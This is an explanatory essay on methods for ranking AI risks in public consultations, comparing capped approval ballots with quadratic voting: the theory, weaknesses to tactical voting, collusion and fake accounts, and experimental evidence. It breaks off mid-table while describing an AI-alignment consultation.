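The severity scores are effectively tied, with only 0.05 points between first place and fifth. If the experts on dangerous capabilities and on false information were two separate samples, that gap would be statistically significant only if individual scores had a standard deviation below about 0.17 points. The real spread was almost certainly much larger, because the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. Their estimates of that chance separate the risks better than the average severity scores do. The gap between 21.5% and 12.8% is about two and a half times its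 standard error, which is fair evidence that the experts think dangerous capabilities are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

On the capped question, the other two risks in the top five were disinformation and influence (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%), in which people no longer share a common set of facts. The study reports that all 272 experts saw this question, but the percentages fit 213 answers, close to the 214 people who finished all three rounds. With 213 answers, the top five risks received 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 ticks. Random ticking would give each risk about 27 ticks and would rarely give any particular risk more than 36, so experts chose all five more often than chance would explain.

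The order within the five is much less certain. Weapons and cyberattacks got 11 more ticks than dangerous capabilities. If nobody ticked both, 103 experts ticked exactly one of the two, and 103 coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The gap would be hard to attribute to chance only if around 40 of the 46 experts who ticked dangerous capabilities had also ticked weapons and cyberattacks. If nobody ticked both, it would take about 680 answers for the same percentage gap to reach the usual 5% significance level.

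The cap therefore identified a leading group of risks but did not rank them reliably. It also showed how divided the experts were, since nearly three-quarters of them left even the most popular risk off their lists.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been thinking about risks outside their own fields, or that they cared about harms the severity scale didn't fully capture. Also, only experts in the field rated the severity of overreliance, while everyone could choose it as a concern. Nobody can tell how much of the difference between 20th and eighth is due to the limit on choices.

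Vote splitting may also have affected the result. The list had separate entries for false information, disinformation and loss of consensus reality. If the last two had been one entry, between 22% and 44% of the experts would have chosen it, depending on how many had ticked both, and it could easily have finished first.

### Tactical ticking

A cap gives people a reason to think about how others will vote. Suppose a laboratory promises to work on the three risks with the most ticks, gives each person three ticks and publishes running totals. Cyberattacks are far ahead, environmental harm and toxic content are far behind, and job loss and privacy loss are nearly tied for third. A participant whose favourites are cyberattacks, environmental harm and toxic content can't change the outcome by ticking them, but might change it by replacing any one of them with job loss.

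In his lecture notes *Strategic Effects in Voting Systems and Duverger's Law*, Miller (2001) explains why hopeless and safe candidates fare differently when voters desert them. A hopeless candidate looks even weaker in the next poll, so more voters leave. If the candidate is safe, the lead shrinks until some of the deserters come back. On an approval ballot, people have no reason to desert a safe candidate, because ticking one candidate doesn't stop them from ticking others.

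If everyone reasons this way and m candidates can win, only about m + 1 will keep substantial support. Cox (1994) derived this result in *Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote* for elections where each voter has one vote and several candidates win, and used Japanese data to test the exceptions his model predicts. So a risk may get a low total because voters think it can't win, even if they are concerned about it. Miller adds that the serious candidates' totals tend to be closer together than their true support, because some voters switch away from the leaders. Tactical voting can thus bring back the near-ties that the cap was meant to remove.

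Theory offers only weak support for caps when voters are this calculating. Lee (2017), in *How long is a piece of string?*, found some justification for a cap equal to the number of winners, as in Zurich, where voters choose seven members of the regional government and may tick up to seven names. But he also showed that if everyone knows everyone else's preferences, a cap can leave no stable outcome unless voters largely agree, because some voters would always want to change their ballots after seeing the result. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, point out that city budget votes with a cap are also open to tactical voting.

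People adjust their ballots when they have something to gain. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) and *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020) describe an experiment in which 104 online participants earned money when certain candidates won, with no cap on how many they could tick. In two scenarios, only 8% to 16% voted in a way the researchers counted as truthful. When three candidates could win, 62% of ballots had exactly three ticks. This suggests that telling people how many risks the organisers will act on could make some of them more selective even without a cap, although a public consultation rarely offers such clear personal rewards.

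Organisers can make tactical voting harder by keeping running totals secret until voting closes. People can still guess, though, and someone who assumes that cyberattacks will win anyway may give their tick to another risk.

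## How quadratic voting works and where its theory stops

When a ballot allows three ticks, all three count the same, even if one risk frightens the participant far more than the other two. To record that difference, organisers can give each person 100 points to divide among the risks, with each point counting as one vote. But under this linear point allocation, a participant who wants to influence the result will usually do best by putting all 100 points on one risk, so the points may not reflect preference intensity.

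Suppose a participant cares 4 units about cyberattacks, 2 each about job loss and privacy loss, and 1 about deepfakes, and that one more vote for any of these risks has the same small chance, p, of getting it onto the organiser's agenda. A point on cyberattacks is worth 4p to her, and a point on job loss 2p. Moving a point from job loss to cyberattacks therefore gains her 2p, and so does moving the next one, because each point still adds one vote and each vote still has the same chance of mattering. The same reasoning applies to the other two risks, so she puts all her points on cyberattacks.

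If everyone reasons like this, the ballot becomes a single-choice vote with larger numbers, and similar risks split their support again. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) describes the same incentive in a related system that gives people extra votes to spread across several proposals. In a large election under that system, a voter typically does best by putting all the extra votes on one proposal.

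Some participants may still divide their points in proportion to their concerns. The participant above would then give cyberattacks 44 points, while someone with identical opinions who votes tactically would give them 100. When the ballots are added together, the tactical voter would have more than twice as much influence on the cyberattack score.

### A price that rises with each vote

Quadratic voting also gives each person a fixed budget of credits, but casting v votes on an item uses v² credits, so each further vote takes more credits than the last. The first vote takes 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5. With 100 credits, a participant can cast 10 votes on one risk or 5 on each of four. *Quadratic Voting*, a guide from RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes the method, states the same rule in reverse, with a person's votes on an item equal to the square root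 of the credits they put on it.

Each additional vote on a risk takes more credits than the last, which gives people a reason to spread their credits across risks. A participant's eighth vote on cyberattacks takes 15 credits, which is more than enough for three votes on a risk she hasn't yet supported.

Her best ballot follows from a short calculation. Let uⱼ be how much she cares about risk j, vⱼ the number of votes she casts on it, n the number of risks and B her budget of credits. If a vote is equally likely to matter on every risk, she should choose her votes to maximise

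u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ, subject to v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ² = B.

At the best ballot, the last credit spent on each risk must bring the same benefit, or she could gain by moving it. A tiny addition to vⱼ brings a benefit of uⱼ per vote and costs 2vⱼ credits per vote, the slope of vⱼ². The ratio uⱼ / 2vⱼ must therefore be the same for every risk, which means that her votes are proportional to her intensities. Choosing the multiple that uses up the budget gives

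v = √B · u / ‖u‖.

Here u is the list of her intensities, v is the list of her votes, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²). Dividing by ‖u‖ removes her overall level of concern and keeps only the proportions. Multiplying by √B then scales the votes so that they use exactly B credits.

For the participant who cares 4, 2, 2 and 1 units about the four risks, ‖u‖ is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. With 100 credits, √B is 10, so each intensity is multiplied by 10/5 = 2. She casts 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes, which uses 64 + 16 + 16 + 4 = 100 credits. Most intensities don't give whole numbers of votes, so if the ballot allows only whole votes, a participant usually has to round.

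Other rising prices would also encourage people to spread their votes, but they would distort the proportions. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, show that if v votes cost v to the power a, the best number of votes is proportional to u to the power 1/(a − 1). Take someone who cares four times as much about cyberattacks as about deepfakes:

| Price of v votes | Votes on cyberattacks for each vote on deepfakes |
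|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | 16 |
| v² | 4 |
| v³ | 2 |

As the power falls towards 1, the ratio grows without limit, and the ballot approaches the result under linear points, where the participant puts every point on one risk. As the power becomes very large, the ratio approaches 1, so the participant casts nearly the same number of votes on both risks.

### From buying votes to spending credits

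The original proposal, Weyl's *Quadratic Vote Buying* (2013), describes a group making a single yes-or-no decision. Each member uses money to buy votes for or against at the quadratic price, and the organiser distributes that member's payment among the others.

The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) explains the pricing with two people, one who values a vote at $2 and one who values it at $4. If votes cost a flat $3, the first person buys none and the second may buy many. Under the quadratic price, the second buys twice as many as the first.

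By the same logic, a minority with strong feelings can defeat a majority that cares less. Suppose two people would each pay $10 to see a proposal pass and a third would pay $30 to stop it. In an ordinary vote, it passes two to one. If all three think an extra vote has the same chance of changing the outcome, they buy votes in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3 and the proposal fails. Economists call this result efficient because stopping the proposal is worth $30 and passing it only $20. Lalley and Weyl proved that, under this assumption of equal chances, only a quadratic price guarantees the efficient result however much each person values the outcome.

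The assumption is not strictly true. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) worked out what fully rational voters would do if each knew their own value for the outcome but only the general distribution of everyone else's. When one side is the clear favourite, most people buy very few votes, so a single extreme opponent may find it worthwhile to buy enough to overturn the result. But the chance of having such a voter shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, and almost everyone else still buys votes nearly in proportion to their values. The expected loss of benefit therefore falls towards zero as the electorate grows.

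In their 2018 paper, Lalley and Weyl replace money with "voice credits" that still work much like money. Each voter has a large stock and can save credits for later decisions, so spending them now leaves fewer for later. A survey usually gives everyone the same small budget, such as 100 credits, which expire when the ballot closes. The equal budget prevents richer people from buying more influence. But because the credits expire, participants have no reason to save any, so someone who barely cares about AI spends all 100, just like someone who cares deeply.

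When voters spend expiring credits instead of money, the derivation of the sincere ballot still holds within each person's budget, as long as a vote seems equally likely to matter on every risk. The proof of the main efficiency result, that the group will choose the option worth most in total, does not carry over, because expiring credits don't measure how much the outcome is worth to one person compared with another. The finding that losses shrink as the electorate grows does not carry over either. Both results also concern a single yes-or-no decision, while a risk survey has to rank perhaps 24 items.

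The theory is much less developed for several decisions at once. Casella and Sanchez reported in 2019 that nobody had analysed how rational voters would behave in that case. They showed that the efficiency result could extend to this case if voters believe each extra vote on an issue has the same effect, however many they have already cast. Lalley and Weyl's own work implies that this belief is generally false, although Casella and Sanchez suggest the error may be too small for voters to notice.

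Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, later formally defined the fixed-credit version, in which voters choose one winner from several options. They argue that earlier efficiency results for votes bought with money should carry over to this version in large electorates, because each person wants to spend less as the electorate grows, so even a small budget is eventually enough. That argument holds only if spending leaves voters worse off. In the paper's definition, payments no longer affect how well off a voter is, so voters have no reason to spend less than the full budget.

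### What equal budgets leave out

If all of a participant's intensities were ten times larger, her best ballot would stay the same, because ‖u‖ would also be ten times larger. Someone alarmed by every AI risk and someone mildly concerned about each can therefore submit identical ballots. Quadratic votes measure how much a person cares about each risk relative to her other concerns.

This can change which risk wins. Suppose one participant cares 40 units about cyberattacks and 30 about job loss, while another cares 1 unit about job loss and nothing about cyberattacks. With 100 credits each, they vote as follows:

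| | Cyberattacks | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from the alarmed participant | 8 | 6 |
| Votes from the mildly concerned participant | 0 | 10 |
| Total votes | 8 | 16 |
| Total intensity | 40 | 31 |

Job loss gets twice as many votes, although the two participants' combined concern about cyberattacks is greater. The mildly concerned participant has more influence on the job loss score because she has nothing else to spend her credits on.

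Equal budgets can also be defended on principle. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) connects them to relative utilitarianism, the view that a group should put everyone's preferences on a common scale before adding them up. Many people would accept this view for a public vote, since nobody should gain extra power by claiming to be more upset than others. RadicalxChange adds that ordinary rating scales let people "shout" about every issue, while a fixed budget makes them give up influence on one issue to gain it on another.

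The equal budget is a reasonable way to share out influence, but the totals can't show whether the public is alarmed about AI. They also can't show whether concern has risen since last year, because everyone spends the same number of credits in both years. An organiser who wants to know either needs to ask a separate question about concern.

The number of votes a person casts also depends on how many concerns they have. Someone who spreads B credits evenly over n risks puts B/n credits on each, which gives √(B/n) votes per risk and √(nB) votes in total. With 100 credits, the figures are:

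| Risks sharing the credits equally | Votes on each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 49 |

A person with a single concern casts the fewest votes in total, but those 10 votes are the most anyone can give one risk. A participant who supports all 24 risks equally casts almost five times as many votes and has no effect on the order, like someone who ticks every box on an approval ballot.

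Vote totals become misleading when organisers add them up by theme. Suppose 100 people care only about cyberattacks and another 100 care equally about job loss, privacy loss, biased decisions and unequal access. Cyberattacks get 1,000 votes and each of the other risks gets 500. If organisers group those four as "social harms", the group gets 2,000 votes and appears to matter twice as much as cyberattacks, although both camps have the same number of people and credits. Splitting one risk into near-duplicate entries can have a similar effect.

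### Moving credits away from safe risks

The sincere ballot is based on the assumption that one more vote is equally likely to change the result on every risk. Participants who think these chances differ should multiply each intensity uⱼ by pⱼ, the chance that one more vote on risk j changes the result, and make vⱼ proportional to pⱼuⱼ.

Suppose the participant whose sincere ballot was 8, 4, 4 and 2 thinks a vote on cyberattacks is half as likely to matter as a vote on any other risk. She then does best by casting about 5.5 votes on each of her top three risks and 2.8 on deepfakes, so her ballot no longer shows which risk she cares about most. If she is certain that cyberattacks will make the agenda anyway, she does best by giving them no votes and casting about 6.7 each on job loss and privacy loss and 3.3 on deepfakes.

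A capped ballot creates the same temptation, but a voter can only keep a tick or give it up, while credits allow smaller adjustments that are harder to spot in the data. Georgescu and colleagues proved that, under quadratic voting, a voter can sometimes gain by giving another option more votes than they give their true favourite. In their comparison, approval voting does not have this weakness.

Voters can also disagree about how close a contest is. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) examined votes bought with money when nobody knows which side the public prefers. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so supporters of the expected loser think the contest is closer than the favourite's supporters do, and buy more votes. In his examples, the resulting inefficiency never exceeded 5%. Those examples involved one yes-or-no decision, so they give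 little idea of how much these beliefs would distort the ranking of a long list of risks.

### How groups and fake accounts gain

Each extra vote for an item costs a person more than the last, so several people can buy the same number of votes for less than one person can. The LessWrong post *quadratic voting and collusion* gives an example in which two friends have $100 each and care about different causes. If each friend spends all their money on their own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If both friends instead spend $50 on each cause, every $50 buys about 7.1 votes, so each cause gets about 14.1. That is 41% more votes for each cause, although neither friend has changed their mind or spent more.

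Smaller trades also work. Suppose one participant plans to cast 7 votes on job loss and 1 on privacy loss, while another plans the reverse. Each ballot uses 50 credits. If both cast 4 votes on each risk instead, each risk still gets 8 votes, but each person spends only 32 credits and has 18 left for other risks. Georgescu and colleagues analyse trades like this, in which nobody spends more credits and at least one person spends fewer. They expect opportunities for such trades to be common because people rarely have exactly the same priorities.

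Some readers of the LessWrong post replied that this is ordinary coalition-building, like the alliance between the Teamsters, an American trade union, and the civil rights movement. That is a fair reply when a vote is meant to settle a political bargain, but the post's author answers that quadratic voting is supposed to measure accurately how much people care. The author's point matters more for a survey of AI risks, because trading votes makes each friend appear to care about a cause that means nothing to them.

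In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worried that large groups would gain more under quadratic voting than in ordinary elections. He argued that a group's advantage in an ordinary election levels off once its members are sure to vote and know which way, but keeps growing under quadratic voting because the group also has reason to buy more votes. He later added a correction, saying that groups gain from trading votes internally under both systems and that this gain continues as they grow.

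Fake accounts are a more serious threat to an online consultation because splitting credits among accounts avoids the penalty for concentrating them. A person with 10,000 credits in one account could cast only 100 votes on one risk, but someone who controls 100 accounts with 100 credits each could cast 1,000.

Fake accounts can also do more damage under quadratic voting than when everyone has one vote. Suppose 1,000 genuine participants are choosing among four risks. Of these, 520 rank cyberattacks first and job loss second, and the other 480 rank job loss first and cyberattacks second. On a quadratic ballot, each participant casts 7 votes for their first choice, 5 for their second, 5 for another risk and 1 for the last, which uses exactly 100 credits.

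| | Cyberattacks | Job loss | Fake accounts needed to put job loss ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 520 | 480 | 41 |
| Quadratic voting | 6,040 | 5,960 | 9 |

Genuine participants divide their credits among several concerns, so each participant moves the gap between the two leading risks by only 2 votes. A fake account can put all its credits on job loss and move the gap by 10. If the ballot also allows votes against a risk, the account can spend 98 credits on 7 votes for job loss and 7 against cyberattacks, which moves the gap by 14, so six accounts are enough. Fake accounts would lose this advantage if genuine participants also put all their credits on one risk, but the organisers would then lose the information they wanted about how strongly participants feel about each risk.

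Real people can exploit the same gap. Eleven of the 480 job-loss supporters could reverse the result by putting all their credits on job loss, but they would give up their influence on every other risk. The owner of a fake account who cares only about job loss would lose nothing by doing the same.

### Identity checks, secret ballots and large electorates

Checking identities is the most direct defence against fake accounts. In *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, Park and Rivest distinguish elections, where officials can inspect documents at a polling place, from online surveys, where a participant may be identified only by an email address. Anyone can create more email addresses, so an open online consultation on AI risks is highly vulnerable to fake accounts. A consultation that invites a random sample and sends each person a single-use link is much less vulnerable. However, identity checks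 do not stop real people from coordinating.

Secret ballots make coordination riskier because nobody can check whether the others kept their promises. In the example of the two friends, one could break the deal and spend the full $100 on their own cause. That cause would get 17.1 votes, while the loyal friend's would get only 7.1. But according to the LessWrong post, people often keep promises even when nobody can check, and friends may trust each other enough to make the deal anyway.

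Secrecy is also harder to keep than on an ordinary ballot. Park and Rivest describe someone who pays two supporters of a candidate to buy $42.13 worth of votes each, when a first vote costs one cent. If officials publish a list of the amounts spent, even without names or candidates, the buyer can look for two entries of $42.13. For $84.26, the buyer gets about 130 votes, which would cost a single voter $168.52.

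A ballot with 24 risks gives voters many more ways to make their ballot identifiable. A vote buyer could ask for nine votes on job loss and an unusual pattern of single votes on the other risks, then search for that pattern in the published data. Organisers who need individual ballots for their analysis should therefore keep them confidential and publish only totals. This still doesn't prevent someone voting at home from showing another person the screen.

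Defenders also argue that a conspiracy large enough to change a big election would be hard to organise and easy to detect. Weyl estimated how many people it would take in a money-based vote modelled on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage. If nobody suspected a conspiracy, three to seven people with very strong views could make the vote inefficient. He estimated that a stable group would need nearly 100 members, because members might secretly reduce their own spending. If the public expected such a group, other voters would buy more votes in response, and the group would need about a thousand people to do much harm. Weyl did not fully prove the results behind these estimates, but he said he was at least 90% confident in them.

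With a fixed budget, participants who suspect a conspiracy can't react in the way that pushes the number up to a thousand, because they have no extra credits to spend and can only take credits from their other concerns. Consultations on AI are also much smaller than Californian elections. Georgescu and colleagues give the square root of the electorate as an example of how large a harmful coalition might have to be. That is more than 6,000 people in a state of 39 million, but 17 in a consultation of 300, and one campaign group could recruit that many by emailing its members.

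## What experiments with quadratic ballots have found

Researchers have tested quadratic ballots mainly in surveys with no binding outcome, where participants have little reason to trade votes or move credits away from options they expect to win anyway. The results therefore show how the ballot performs when people answer fairly sincerely. Most studies compare it with a Likert scale, on which people rate each item separately, such as from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

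### Spreading out bunched answers

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed registered American voters about ten policy proposals, including background checks for gun buyers and equal pay for women. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the survey. In one, 1,095 people answered on a seven-point Likert scale. In another, 1,048 people each had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes for or against the proposals. The remaining 1,055 did both, starting with the Likert scale.

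Answers about background checks and equal pay clustered at the favourable end of the Likert scale but looked more like a bell curve on the quadratic ballot. Skewness, which is zero when answers are spread symmetrically, went from −1.61 to −0.31 for background checks and from −1.43 to −0.24 for equal pay. Skewness was closer to zero on the quadratic ballot for eight of the ten proposals.

Some of this change comes from arithmetic. Four votes use 16 credits, so a voter with 100 credits can cast four or more votes on at most six proposals, whatever they think of the other four. The answers would spread out even if people chose at random which proposals to give fewer votes.

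Among people who completed both the Likert and quadratic surveys, 13.1% gave at least eight of the ten proposals the strongest Likert rating, for or against. Only 7.2% cast three or more quadratic votes on at least eight proposals, although casting three votes on each of eight proposals takes only 72 credits. One participant gave the strongest Likert rating to everything except the deportation of illegal immigrants, but on the quadratic ballot put more weight on guns, healthcare, abortion and the fight against ISIS, and less on the minimum wage. An approval ballot would have recorded almost none of these differences in weight.

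To check whether the extra detail meant anything, Quarfoot and colleagues asked everyone which issues they wanted more information on, so that they could take action. Such a request accompanied about 42% of the strongest Likert ratings in favour of a proposal and about 43% of the quadratic ballots with three or more votes in favour. But people who cast exactly three votes asked less often than people who cast four or more, so the quadratic votes separated two groups that the Likert scale had lumped together. The requests are fairly weak evidence of commitment, because ticking a box takes almost no effort and participants could tick as many as they liked.

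The quadratic ballots also contained surprisingly few zeros. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some people used leftover credits on issues they didn't care about. If so, a single vote could mean either mild concern or a wish to use up credits. A ballot with 24 risks could collect many of these votes, and they would count the same as any others.

### Matching votes to behaviour

*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a more demanding measure. It reports two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One asked which social causes the government should fund, and the other asked about different aspects of watching a video. According to a summary by the researchers' group, the Crowd Dynamics Lab, participants also entered a lottery for $35 and stated how much of the prize they would donate towards each option if they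 won.

Quadratic answers matched the donations significantly better than Likert answers did, with a medium to large effect. Medium and large credit budgets gave a closer match than small ones, so a budget that suits a short list may be too small for a long one. In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, 100 credits came to ten per proposal, but on a list of 24 risks the same budget comes to only about four per risk. Organisers would need to give each voter 240 credits to keep the ratio at ten.

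Using donations from a fixed prize as the benchmark may favour the quadratic ballot, since donating and quadratic voting both make people divide a limited amount among the options. If that fully explained the result, a ballot with a linear price should match the donations at least as well, because a dollar costs the same whichever charity it goes to. The Crowd Dynamics Lab tested this in a third experiment. In its preliminary results, neither a linear price with a fixed budget nor a quadratic price without a budget was significantly better than Likert. The group concludes that a ballot needs both a quadratic price and a fixed budget. The summary gives no sample sizes, though, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

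Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran the most informative comparison, because they included a cheap rival to the quadratic ballot. They randomly assigned 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the US population to one of three surveys about ten policies:

- The Likert group said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and whether they did so a little, moderately or a great deal.
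- A second group answered the same questions and also rated how important each issue was to them personally, from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two answers.
- The quadratic group spent up to 100 credits on votes for or against the policies.

The researchers then tested which answers predicted whether people would act on their opinions. Participants could promise part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, to groups campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 people completed a second survey, in which they could write comments for senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. The researchers counted the characters in each comment. Participants could also change a gift to a stranger after learning which causes the stranger had supported.

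A good measure should show a large difference in behaviour between people at opposite ends of its scale. For donations on gun control, this difference was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic votes than with Likert answers. It was also significantly larger with quadratic votes for donations on immigration. In the second survey, quadratic votes showed differences at least twice as large as Likert answers did on all four measures of behaviour, but these results are less certain because the sample was smaller.

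The rules on the research funds turned out to forbid political donations, so the lottery winners received the full $100. Participants believed they were giving money away when they made their choices, so this doesn't undermine the results.

### How much the quadratic price adds to an importance question

Cavaillé and colleagues conclude in their abstract that quadratic votes and a Likert scale with an added importance question both identify committed people better than a plain Likert scale does. Their detailed results support this much more firmly for quadratic votes. Adding the importance question produced no statistically clear improvement on any of the six measures, and in the second survey it increased the differences in behaviour by at most 50%.

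That doesn't prove that quadratic votes are better than the importance question. The advantage was fairly clear for donations, but in the second survey the researchers could not rule out that the two methods performed equally well. They also lost more of the quadratic data, 10% in total compared with 4% for each of the other methods. About 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% elsewhere. Answering the importance question ten times took people about as long as filling in the quadratic ballot, not counting a 90-second video that explained the credits.

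Cavaillé and colleagues suggest quadratic votes for highly politicised issues, where people may exaggerate their opinions to support their party, and think an importance question might be enough for other issues. For AI risks, the choice also depends on how closely people agree. An importance question doesn't limit how many risks people can rate highly, so participants who tick all 24 risks can also rate all 24 as extremely important.

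Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay on the Likert scale, so the answers revealed little about who cared most. On the quadratic ballot, which gave respondents a limited budget of votes, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes cast in favour. The importance question showed some of this pattern, mainly in its top category. If almost everyone selects an AI risk on an approval ballot, the result could hide similar differences between people the risk threatens directly and those who merely disapprove of it.

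However, these tests compare people on the same issue, while an organiser needs to compare issues. A ballot may be good at identifying who cares most about gun control but still rank it wrongly among national priorities. The 2021 experiments come closer, because each participant divided donations among several options, but they measured how well individual answers matched behaviour, not whether a second sample would produce the same ranking.

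None of these three studies compared quadratic voting with a limit of three ticks, which also forces people to choose and takes much less explaining. Cavaillé and colleagues leave open whether the benefit comes from the quadratic price or from making people consider all the issues together, and suggest testing linear prices and rankings to find out. Until someone runs such tests, an organiser can't tell how much of the benefit a simpler ballot would provide.

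### When votes decide who wins

Casella and Sanchez asked whether recording how strongly voters felt would change the winners. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk to vote on four propositions being prepared for the state ballot. These concerned bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants voted for or against each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four according to importance.

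The researchers then assigned people at random to one of two new ballots. With storable votes, participants could add one bonus vote to any proposition. The other ballot was a simplified form of quadratic voting, with four choices:

| Colour chosen | Propositions voted on | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
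| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The weights roughly follow the square-root rule, so putting all four ordinary votes on one proposition gives √4 = 2 votes. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for each proposition that passed.

After data cleaning, 306 people remained in the storable-votes group and 313 in the quadratic group. Both new ballots produced the same four winners as ordinary majority voting. The immigration proposition came closest to changing. In the quadratic group, it failed by 136 people to 130, and by 124.6 to 124.4 after weighting.

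One set of four results is too little to judge a voting method, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's responses. They scored each method by how much of the possible benefit it achieved:

score = (W − R) / (W* − R).

Here W is the number of importance points held by people on the winning sides, R is the number expected if coin tosses decided every proposition, and W* is the number if the side with more points always won. A score of 0% is no better than chance, and 100% is the best possible result.

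Quadratic voting scored 98% on average, compared with 94% for majority voting with the same electorates. In the other group, storable votes scored 85% and majority voting scored 71%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The minority side won at least one proposition in about 30% of the quadratic voting simulations and 35% of the storable votes simulations.

Minorities sometimes won for reasons other than caring more. Among the quadratic simulations with at least one minority victory, 31% had a worse total result than majority voting would have given. The share for storable votes was 11%, but most of that gap came from chance differences between the two groups of participants. When the researchers combined the groups and modelled how people would vote, the shares were 13% for quadratic voting and 14% for storable votes.

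Participants also concentrated their votes more than the sincere quadratic ballot would recommend, at least with these four fixed choices. Based on their importance points, about 24% should have chosen the single red vote, but 40% did. Casella and Sanchez found in their working paper that giving everyone an additional ordinary vote on each proposition greatly reduced the number of harmful minority victories, and they recommend this change for their data.

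These results support quadratic voting as a modest improvement on majority rule for a few yes-or-no decisions. They are weaker evidence of how well it ranks risks. Because every voter gets the same 100 points, the ballots also can't show whether one side was more alarmed overall.

Even if a quadratic survey measures opinion better, officials may not act differently. Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested this in a pilot in Brisbane, Australia, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* They gave city councillors summaries of residents' opinions on ten issues, taken from either quadratic or Likert surveys. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely, with slopes of 0.74 for quadratic surveys and 0.71 for Likert. The council has only 27 members, so the pilot could have missed even a fairly large effect. The researchers add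 that councillors may distrust surveys or vote as their party tells them.

### The effort of filling in a long ballot

Quadratic ballots take more effort to fill in, though sometimes only slightly more. In the ten-proposal survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, people spent an average of 132 seconds on the quadratic ballot and 102 seconds on the Likert version, and revised their answers about five times rather than once. Completion rates were similar, at 65% and 68%.

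In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 41 people for a laboratory study and kept the data from 40, with ten in each of four groups. Participants used quadratic votes to show which social issues needed more support, from a list of either 6 or 24. Half voted on a plain screen listing all the options. The others first saw the options one at a time and sorted them as positive, neutral or negative, then voted on the sorted list.

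Afterwards, participants rated the workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100 and described how they had made their choices. The researchers noted who seemed to have settled for an answer that was merely good enough:

| Ballot | Average time | Average workload | Settled for "good enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 options, plain screen | 2.3 minutes | 43 | 6 of 10 |
| 6 options, sorted first | 3.0 minutes | 35 | 0 of 10 |
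| 24 options, plain screen | 7.5 minutes | 35 | 5 of 10 |
| 24 options, sorted first | 11.9 minutes | 42 | 3 of 10 |

The long ballots took about 3.6 times as long as the short ones. The workload ratings don't show that the long ballots felt harder, since the differences could easily have arisen by chance in such small groups. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some people with the long, plain list may have avoided strain by thinking less. But nearly as many people settled for "good enough" on that list as on the short one, so the study gives little evidence that length caused people to take this shortcut.

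The study gives better evidence that sorting first changed how people worked. With 24 options, participants who used a plain screen jumped about nine more positions around the list per option than those who had sorted it. They also tended to compare only a few issues at a time, while people who had sorted the list more often considered their priorities as a whole. Those who sorted first took more than four minutes longer.

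Credits remained difficult to use even with sorting. Thirty of the 40 participants found it mentally demanding to decide exactly how many votes to cast. Five were confused about how credits, votes and results were related, even though everyone had watched a video and passed a quiz. A few started with four votes because the tutorial had used four in its example. If many people did that in a real consultation, the organisers' choice of example would affect the totals.

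Cheng and colleagues recommend quadratic ballots for short lists or for important decisions that justify the effort. For 24 AI risks, voters would need roughly 8 to 12 minutes to complete the ballot, plus time to learn the rules. The laboratory participants had a 32-inch screen and a researcher nearby to answer questions. Someone voting on a phone would have neither. People who find the ballot confusing may be the most likely to give up, which would make the remaining voters less representative.

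Organisers could avoid much of this trouble by holding an approval vote to cut the list to about six risks, then using credits only on a short second ballot. They would still need to check that people understood the second ballot. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, written after an online pilot there, advises treating the results of any new voting procedure as potentially unrepresentative until the whole public understands it.

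### A quadratic vote on changing an AI model

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, used quadratic voting in an AI consultation called Inclusive.AI. They recruited 114 people in the United States who used generative AI. Participants considered GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and one another, and voted on how future models should interpret political videos.

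The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting, and two used weighted voting, which is linear point allocation with tokens as the points. For each method, one group had equal tokens per person, and in the other 20% of the participants held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

Participants could divide their tokens among four options. The table gives the average share that they put on each:

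| Group | More specific facts | Analyse speakers' emotions | Add user feedback | Keep current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
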